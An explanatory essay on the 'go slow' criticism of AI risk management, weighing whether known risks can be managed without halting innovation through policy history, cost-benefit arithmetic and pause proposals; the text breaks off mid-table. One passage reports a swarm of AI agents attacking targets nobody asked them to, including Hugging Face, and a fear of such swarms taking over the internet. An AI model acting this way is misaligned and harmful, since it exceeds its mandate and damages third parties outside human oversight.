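# The "go slow" criticism of AI risk management, and the case that known risks can be managed without halting innovation

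## What is the "go slow" criticism, and what is the reply to it?

The "go slow" criticism of AI safety work is that safety measures slow technical progress, or that the people who propose them want progress to slow. Many of the critics are technology executives and investors. They direct the criticism at safety advocates, meaning anyone who presses for measures against harm from AI, whether or not that person wants slower development. The common reply is that engineers and regulators already know how to limit a technology's known harms while it develops quickly, and that they can do the same for AI.

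The debate predates today's AI. In a 2017 essay, *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything*, technology policy analyst Adam Thierer described two opposite default rules for new inventions. Under "permissionless innovation", people may try new things unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society deals with problems later. Under the precautionary principle, developers must first prove that an invention will cause no harm. Thierer prefers permissionless innovation, but he concedes that its defenders rarely want to abolish any law and that versions of the precautionary principle vary in strictness.

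*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, called for slower development, while the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Much of the disagreement concerned frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. It also concerned safety tests, which check whether a model can or will do something dangerous and whether the safeguards against it work.

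### The criticism, premise by premise

Critics seldom set out the whole argument in order. Assembled from what they have written and said, it runs like this:

1. Progress in AI brings large benefits.
2. Safety measures delay that progress.
3. Delay costs lives, wealth or national position.
4. The dangers are speculative, or people can fix them as they appear.
5. So the measures do more harm than good.

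Safety advocates mostly agree that AI has benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace but also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The benefits alone therefore cannot settle whether to slow down, but their size still matters. Results in medicine and economic growth would show how much people lose from a month's delay.

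It is harder to say in general whether safety measures delay progress. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, rejects the choice between safety and innovation as a false one, yet his article *Beyond the False Dichotomy* lists several ways rules can hinder innovation: compliance takes money from research, bans remove some uses, and liability cuts into profit. He expects requirements on the system itself to be the heaviest burden, because they can exclude a technique or force a developer to pay for human oversight. He expects duties to keep documents to be a lighter one. But he also notes that clear rules and public trust can attract investment and customers. The record of other regulated industries would be relevant evidence on whether safety measures cause delay, as would developers' own accounts of the time and money that safety work takes.

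The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the case against delay bluntly: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." Fortune (2023) quoted the line and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI might end. The harm from delay depends on which systems a measure affects and for how long, since a month's delay to a system that finds drugs leads to more deaths than a month's delay to one that writes advertisements. The national version of the argument is that delay would help rivals, above all China. Its strength depends on how large the American lead is and whether those rivals would slow down too.

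The premise about danger combines two claims that a critic can hold separately. One is that the dangers are speculative. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. A person could accept that estimate and still worry about smaller harms or later years. The other claim is that people can repair harm after it appears, which is close to Thierer's view that responding after the fact is almost always preferable to imposing controls in advance.

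A record of real incidents would weaken the claim that the dangers are speculative. Weakening the claim that people can fix them would take evidence of damage that spread too fast to contain or that nobody could undo. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that the dangers are real, but Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, which fits the view that such failures can be fixed. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

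### Motives and effects

The five steps above all concern the effects of safety measures, but critics often question motives too. They claim that safety advocates want slowness for its own sake, or rules that hold back their competitors. Amodei reports that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of "doomerism" and of regulatory capture (bending rules to a company's own advantage).

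Whether a policy's supporters want to slow AI down is a separate question from whether the policy would do so. Someone who wants AI to stop may propose a published test report that delays nothing, while someone who wants AI as soon as possible may back a licensing scheme that causes a year's delay.

Some advocates do want AI development to slow down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that he wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. Others ask only for the ability to slow down if it proves necessary. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Advocates' proposals and surveys of their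 views are the right evidence about their motives, but finding out whether an audit delays a release requires looking at release schedules.

### The reply, premise by premise

The reply has fewer steps:

1. The main risks of AI are known.
2. People can estimate known risks and reduce them.
3. Most of that work can run alongside development.
4. So developers can limit the harm at little cost in speed.

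Risk here means the likelihood and severity of a harm, considered together. An accident that costs $50 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year causes the same average loss, $500,000 a year, as a disaster that costs $5 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A regulator may still set a stricter limit for the disaster, because a society can absorb many small losses more easily than one enormous one.

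A risk is known if people understand how it would cause harm well enough to estimate the risk and test a safeguard against it. A risk can be unknown because nobody has thought of it. Even a risk with a name and a large literature can be unknown, if nobody can yet say how likely it is or what would prevent it.

Much of the dispute over the reply is about how many of AI's risks fall into that last group. Amodei names loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared AI with nuclear power, where analysts estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core, and with medicines, where trials measure effects on health indicators chosen in advance. He argued that AI's dangers were broader and less well defined.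 To estimate the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, an analyst would need to know which steps of the work AI makes easier, for which weapons and for what kind of person. In December 2024 there were no cases to study and no statistics from which to calculate a frequency. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed the financial tie.) How far the incidents since then support his view depends on whether developers had already listed the hazards that caused them.

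Some people agree on what the risks are but disagree about whether developers can reduce them far enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the right choices can make them "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Testing safeguards under determined attack would help settle this, at least for misuse. Such tests would be weaker evidence about a future system more capable than any yet tested.

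People who otherwise disagree support the premise that safety work can run alongside development. Karnofsky suggested that companies build their risk management the way they build products, releasing an early version and revising it as they learn. His main example was the if-then commitment, a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a test shows a stated capability. Until then, development continues. Huamani reported that Huang, who opposes new AI laws, said of innovation and safety, "You can definitely have both at the same time." Both supporters and opponents of regulation can use this reply because it leaves open who will make companies do the safety work.

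Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports a slower pace but, in Huamani's account, said that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) He thinks these interventions are worth it, whereas the reply holds that their costs are small. Herbosch is closer to the reply, arguing that a few narrow duties, such as good documentation and clear lines of accountability, could provide most of the safety with minimal harm to innovation. Data on delays and budgets would show which of them is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ from one safety measure to another.

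The two arguments meet in a single comparison. Suppose that a measure delays useful AI by d weeks, that each week of delay costs v, and that the measure costs a further k to carry out. Suppose also that it lowers the probability of a harm of size H from p to q. On average the measure does more harm than good if

d × v + k > (p − q) × H.

An invented example shows how the answer depends on the figures. Suppose a measure causes a two-week delay at $100 million a week and has $20 million in direct costs, so the left side is $220 million. If the measure cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the right side is $500 million and the measure is worth having. If it cuts the chance from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, the right side is $50 million and the critics are right. Critics who call the dangers speculative are saying that p is tiny, and those who expect to fix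 problems as they appear are saying that H is modest. Those who reply to the critics think that d is small and that the measure reduces p significantly. For several of the gravest harms, nobody has a well-founded estimate of p.

Karnofsky noted that some people would delay AI until risk management is mature, while others would cite its immaturity as a reason to delay regulation and let AI development go ahead without restrictions. He thought both options looked less appealing given that maturity could take decades.

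### Five things called "slowing"

The delay d is hard to discuss because people use "slowing down" for at least five different things.

| Name | What changes | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Work on some kind of AI stops | No date set |
| Pause | Work stops | After a set time, or when a stated condition is met |
| Pacing | Work continues at a limited rate, so that safety work can keep up | When the limit no longer applies |
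| Later release | A finished model reaches users later, while research goes on | On the new release date |
| Added cost | The developer spends money, staff time or computing power on safety, and no date need move | When the measure no longer applies |

People who reject one of these often accept another. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He wants pacing, which he writes in his September essay "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but does mean taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. Lifland wants a pause followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing ahead, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

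Huang wants the United States to move as quickly as possible. But *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said laboratories that cannot control their models should not ship them. Following that advice would delay releases, possibly by a long time, so a critic who objects to slowing in general would also have to object to Huang's position.

### A two-week delay

A hypothetical release shows how testing can delay a product without delaying research. A developer finishes training a frontier model on 1 March and could release it that day. Instead, an outside team spends two weeks testing whether the model will help a novice break into a company's computers. The length is realistic, since Elon Musk has suggested giving competitors "a week or two" to review a new model, Huamani reported. The test finds nothing alarming, and the model goes on sale on 15 March. The developer's researchers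 still begin work on the next model on 1 March, as planned, with the same staff and computers.

Suppose the developer finishes a model every 26 weeks and tests each one in the same way. Without tests, the tenth model would come out in week 260. With them, it would come out in week 262, because each test overlaps with work on the next model and the delays do not add up. If the researchers had to wait for each test to end before starting the next model, the tenth would come out in week 280, and the developer would produce models about 7 percent more slowly. Project planners call the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date the critical path. A two-week test delays the schedule by two weeks per model if it is on that path, but by only two weeks in total if it is not.

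In real projects, a bad result may mean months of repairs. The testers may need engineers or computing power that the next model also needs, and a small company may depend on income from one release to pay for the next. A developer may also use its newest model to help build the one after it. A rule that kept the developer's own staff from using the model until the test ended would then delay research, while a rule about public release would not. Using models to build their successors has become more important, since Amodei attributes the faster progress from the summer of 2026 onward mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

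## Who has made the criticism, and what did it change?

### Precaution, permission and GPT-2

The precautionary principle entered international politics through environmental policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued the stricter Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Thierer objects mostly to the stricter version.

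Adam Thierer's 2014 book, *Permissionless Innovation*, opposed restricting inventions such as commercial drones and driverless cars in advance. He thought that basing policy on worst-case scenarios would prevent the best outcomes. His favourite example was the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce whose first principle was that the private sector should lead, and American companies went on to dominate the industry. This is decent evidence that light rules and fast growth can go together, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because most of the early internet's harms grew slowly enough for companies and courts to respond, and critics and safety advocates disagree about whether AI's harms will.

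The dispute reached language models in February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the laboratory would withhold the full model because of possible "malicious applications" and publish a much smaller one, as an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI mainly feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. The decision delayed only the full model's release, and research continued.

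Opinion split at once over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for releasing it, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, mocked OpenAI for its caution.

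OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019. *GPT-2 1.5B release* noted that larger language models had appeared since August, but that OpenAI had kept to its plan so that others would have a complete example of a staged release. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had by then looked for malicious use and found none, but had found helpful uses such as completing code. Other researchers thought that successful copies of GPT-2 had made withholding the model pointless.

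In September 2026, after Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI in 2019, called for a slower pace, LeCun again brought up the GPT-2 decision, saying that he had laughed at it then and that people should laugh now too, according to 吕 (2026), in *保安全还是保速度？* ("Safety or speed?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He is right that the feared misuse did not show up during the months of staged release. But OpenAI had described a possibility, watched for it and released the model when it did not appear, and outsiders waited about nine months. The copies suggest that one laboratory's restraint achieves little if others can soon build the same thing. A false alarm about a text generator in 2019 is still poor evidence about agents that have since broken into other companies' systems.

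### From a manifesto to a veto

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* appeared in October 2023, seven months after an open letter had asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models. Besides the line about deceleration leading to deaths, it has a section on enemies, which Andreessen describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. He claims that a campaign against technology has run for six decades under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He therefore rejects risk management by name, and the reply to the "go slow" criticism depends on it. He gives no specific argument against it. He argues instead against the precautionary principle, which he blames for holding back nuclear power.

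The manifesto did not attack a particular bill, but Andreessen's earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), opposed rules that would let only a few approved companies build advanced AI. In May 2023, Altman had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one.

In 2024 the debate moved to California, where State Senator Scott Wiener proposed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious failures. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm all opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers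 out of the state, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that developers would be reluctant to publish models if they were held responsible for what other people did with modified copies. Anthropic asked for changes, obtained several and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owns a competing laboratory, xAI, supported the bill.

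The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His message mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, but his main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored where people would use them, so a small model in a hospital or power grid might escape it. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and which protects whistleblowers. SB 53 left out the duties to keep a shutdown capability and hire auditors, so the critics defeated the parts of SB 1047 most likely to slow developers down.

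### The criticism in Washington

Vice President JD Vance made the criticism at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The summit series had begun in Britain in 2023 with safety as its theme, but Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he complained about European rules on online content and data protection. He also said that when a huge incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it serves the public or the incumbent.

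The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. The effect on European law is harder to judge. That same week the European Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive, and in May 2026 European negotiators agreed to delay the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027, as PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) noted. European companies had also been asking for relief, so Vance was at most partly responsible for these changes.

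At home, the administration's allies tried to limit state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters repeated the criticism's claims about delay and national position, arguing that companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules and still beat China. Governors and attorneys general of both parties objected, partly because the measure would have blocked state laws against deepfakes and laws protecting children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

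Trump took up the idea in the autumn. In a post that Fox News quoted, he wrote that state overregulation was threatening a "Major Growth Engine". In a later post, which appears in Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*, he promised an executive order to create "One Rulebook", arguing that companies could not be expected to get fifty approvals. He signed the order in December 2025. It could not cancel state laws by itself, and SB 53 took effect in January.

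EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) reports that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill of more than 250 pages. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years but leave states in charge of how people use AI. It would also require outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. EY thought a sweeping federal law unlikely that year. The draft illustrates a gap in the argument against state laws. If the problem is having fifty different sets of rules, a strict federal law would solve it as well as a lenient one.

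In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of bad faith. He wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and was to blame for a wave of state regulation that hurt startups. The Decoder linked the charge to Anthropic's support for SB 53. Newsom had already signed that bill, so the attack did not affect it. Amodei replied in a public statement, quoting Vance's remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that the aim should be more of the good and less of the bad. Amodei said this was exactly Anthropic's view.

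### An order on testing, shelved and then signed

The criticism had its most visible effect in May 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The White House then drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

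Under the draft, the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test to decide which models had dangerous hacking abilities. Developers of those models could give the government access for up to 90 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Taking part was voluntary, and the draft ruled out any compulsory licence. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to a Food and Drug Administration for AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). But that agency can keep a drug off the market, and the draft gave nobody that power over AI models.

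Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives attending, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, named Sacks and Zuckerberg as key figures in the lobbying and wrote that many of Trump's supporters wanted AI regulation.

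Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) reported that Trump postponed the signing because he feared the order "could have been a blocker". He also told journalists that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. One industry source raised more practical objections, asking Axios why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding security flaws, and whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft.

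Lobbyists stopped the first version of the order in one night. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order without a ceremony. The main change was a cut in the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) keeps the NSA's classified test, the voluntary scheme and the provision that the order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

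How much delay they prevented depended on when the government tested a model. Both figures were upper limits, and a developer that allowed testing while its own staff were still preparing the release might have lost no time at all. A developer that finished a model and then waited out the whole period would have lost three months under the draft and one month under the final order. Such a delay could matter for competition with China. Trump had claimed in January that the United States led "by a lot", but *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) found that experts put the lead at a few months. If every American release waited 90 days and no Chinese release did, the wait could use up most of that lead in products on sale. It would not reduce the lead in research, because research could continue during the wait.

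Opponents had a better argument about where the scheme might lead. Thierer, whom Lennett quoted, called its "voluntarism" a fiction and predicted that officials would use such orders to gain control over other aspects of AI, including content. O'Brien reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order was a step in the right direction but feared that the NSA's discretion could be used against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders complained instead that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

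### Trump's remarks of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. Reporters asked Trump about it the next day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that he accepted some "guardrails" without describing any, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that they concerned "things that won't happen". He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins."

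The following day Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speaker. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, quoted Trump as saying that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". This is the most extreme form of the premise that the dangers are speculative. It is hard to reconcile with the order he had signed in June, which acknowledges that advanced AI brings new national security problems, unless he was calling only AI takeover a hoax, and not hacking.

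Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, instead told the laboratories that they set the pace themselves and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson called for safety measures that would preserve the country's lead, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, urged slower development. Superville and Tang noted that neither proposed anything concrete. Former vice president Kamala Harris called for federal oversight and international agreements, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

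### Who would profit from safety rules?

A rule can attract both sincere supporters and people who profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained a day without competition. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen applied the idea to AI, with worried researchers as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers.

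A safety rule might shut out smaller rivals by imposing a fixed cost. If an audit cost every developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), one with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on the audit, while one with $20 million would spend 25 percent. The rule would protect the larger company even if everyone who voted for it cared only about safety.

Critics made this charge against the pacing proposals within days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic, since the government would require everyone to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already did. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The timing did look convenient. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the essay came out a day after news that Anthropic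 hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company was still signing enormous contracts for computing power. Global Times has an interest too, since it is a Chinese state newspaper and the proposals included tighter controls on chip exports to China. The contracts are still evidence that Anthropic expects to keep growing, but a company can prepare for growth and also want a limit that binds both itself and its competitors.

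EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) listed other possible gains for the leading laboratories. A slowdown could prevent harsher laws, give the companies time to earn back their spending, and provide a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving. The last of these fits badly with Amodei's statement that progress had sped up since the summer.

Some evidence suggests that large AI companies did not want safety rules as a barrier against newcomers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which could have served as one. Anthropic's proposals have tended to spare small firms. The transparency rules it proposed in July 2025 would have applied only to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in spending on research or equipment, according to PPC Land. Such thresholds protect startups, at least until they grow, but they do not help a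 large rival with a different way of working. LeCun's complaint concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2026 he accused Amodei of having exaggerated dangers since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw such models. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban, Faisal (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. A rule could still make open release impractical without banning it, for instance by requiring developers to monitor every user.

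Sacks and Karpf agree about capture, but Sacks takes it as a reason to have fewer rules, while Karpf wants the government to write and enforce them. He expects evaluators who work in a company's offices without state backing to become as compliant as Enron's auditors were.

Critics also say that talk of danger sells the product. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that they had long called this "doom marketing". At a Goldman Sachs conference, Huang made the point about fears of AI hacking, asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". Anthropic's handling of Mythos is consistent with this criticism, since a model that alarms the Treasury gets a lot of free publicity. It is also consistent with real caution, because the company gave up sales by limiting access. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the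 announcement alone, but they can if they get to test whether the model does what Anthropic warned about.

The critics also have financial interests. Nvidia supplies the chips that most advanced AI runs on, and slower AI development would probably reduce its orders. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies. Meta and xAI build models that the May draft might have covered. But financial interest doesn't reliably predict what any of them will say. Musk owned an AI laboratory throughout, yet he backed SB 1047 in 2024, reportedly opposed the testing order in May 2026 and agreed with Amodei in September.

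### What a motive can and cannot settle

If a man who sells fire alarms says that a school has none, he has a motive to say so, but we can check by looking at the school's ceilings. Most of the dispute about AI safety measures is similar, because a review or an audit has the same effects whoever proposes it. It is a fallacy to reject a claim because the speaker would profit from it, or to accept it because the speaker seems selfless.

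Motive matters when listeners have to take someone's word, as when an AI company describes an unreleased model or a chipmaker reassures the public about systems it has not tested. In a hypothetical case, a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A neutral laboratory would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50 percent. A company that profits from alarm might issue a warning 90 percent and 60 percent of the time, respectively, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 14 percent. The company's warning is much weaker evidence of danger, but it is still no reason to think the model safe.

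For the same reason, statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. 吕 reported that Altman put off OpenAI's sale of shares while stressing the risks of AI. Huang, who would lose orders if his customers slowed down, said AI companies should pause or pace their work if they feel they are out of control.

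## Do safety advocates want to slow AI down?

Some safety advocates openly call for slower AI development. Others want governments to be able to slow it if necessary, and others want safeguards that they think would slow it little or not at all. Critics often treat them all as one movement. The claim about motives is easier to judge from what each group has requested.

### Requests for a pause

The best-known request is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its more than 31,000 signers asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety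 protocols that should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Critics are right that these signers wanted a slowdown, but it was a narrow one. The letter rules out "a pause on AI development in general". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other AI research could continue and companies could keep selling existing systems. The letter is vaguer about how the pause would end. Six months was a minimum, and the signers did not explain what should happen if adequate safety protocols weren't ready by then. The protocols were supposed to ensure that systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, which could have kept laboratories waiting for years.

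In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms people on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signers. The conditions for lifting the ban make it technically a pause, but it could easily become a halt because the statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists or how much public support is enough.

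The institute denies that it wants slower AI. Hardin (2026) wrote in its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that leading figures wanted "secure innovation" through controllable tools for health, energy and education, "rather than slowing down AI development". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". This is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". A company planning to build superintelligence would lose time if it had to wait for a scientific consensus. The denial is more convincing for a company that makes a specialised medical tool, although even that company might depend on general models that laboratories build on the way to superintelligence.

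Signers of the statement also disagree about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, spoke of the research needed "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to reach for it.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, to stop the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt. PauseAI accepts that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, may have no solution, in which case it wants the pause to be permanent.

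One part of PauseAI's proposal supports the suspicion that advocates back some rules for reasons other than the obvious ones. Under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down", PauseAI recommends a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, which it expects to help with copyright problems and also slow progress towards superintelligence. It also recommends making developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. Critics therefore have some reason to ask who supports a copyright bill and why. But PauseAI publishes its reasons, and other supporters of such a bill, such as novelists who want royalties, may not share them.

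### A request for brakes

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They noted that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop such "technical and governance tools". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

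A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list from 28 July, the day of publication, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total soon rose to 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed.

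The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quoted a rough calculation from LinkedIn headcounts that put the signers at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Many senior people evidently share the worry, but we can't tell from the list what a typical employee thinks. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so it wasn't a revolt against management. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

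Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and "they don't want a pause". The signers' published comments are more varied. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but promised to fight any permanent pause. Signing this statement is therefore poor evidence that someone wants AI to slow down now.

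Some early critics thought the statement too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse, and that its engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also doubted that the security measures and oversight the signers want more time for could restrain a self-improving superintelligence.

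Other critics saw the statement as a step towards international tyranny or a scheme for profit. Zvi, who endorsed it, complained that many opponents ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down. The difference matters, but critics have a fair reason to discount it, because governments are more likely to slow AI down once they have the means to do it.

Axios raised the problem of China, as well as the enormous sums that investors have staked on AI. It called the race a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each competitor does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if nobody raced. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had questioned this picture years earlier. In a simple game from Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*, building AI costs a player one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from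 the other. Grace then added a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units and nobody wins anything. If p is the chance of destruction when anyone builds, her payoffs work out on average as follows:

| | You build | You hold back |
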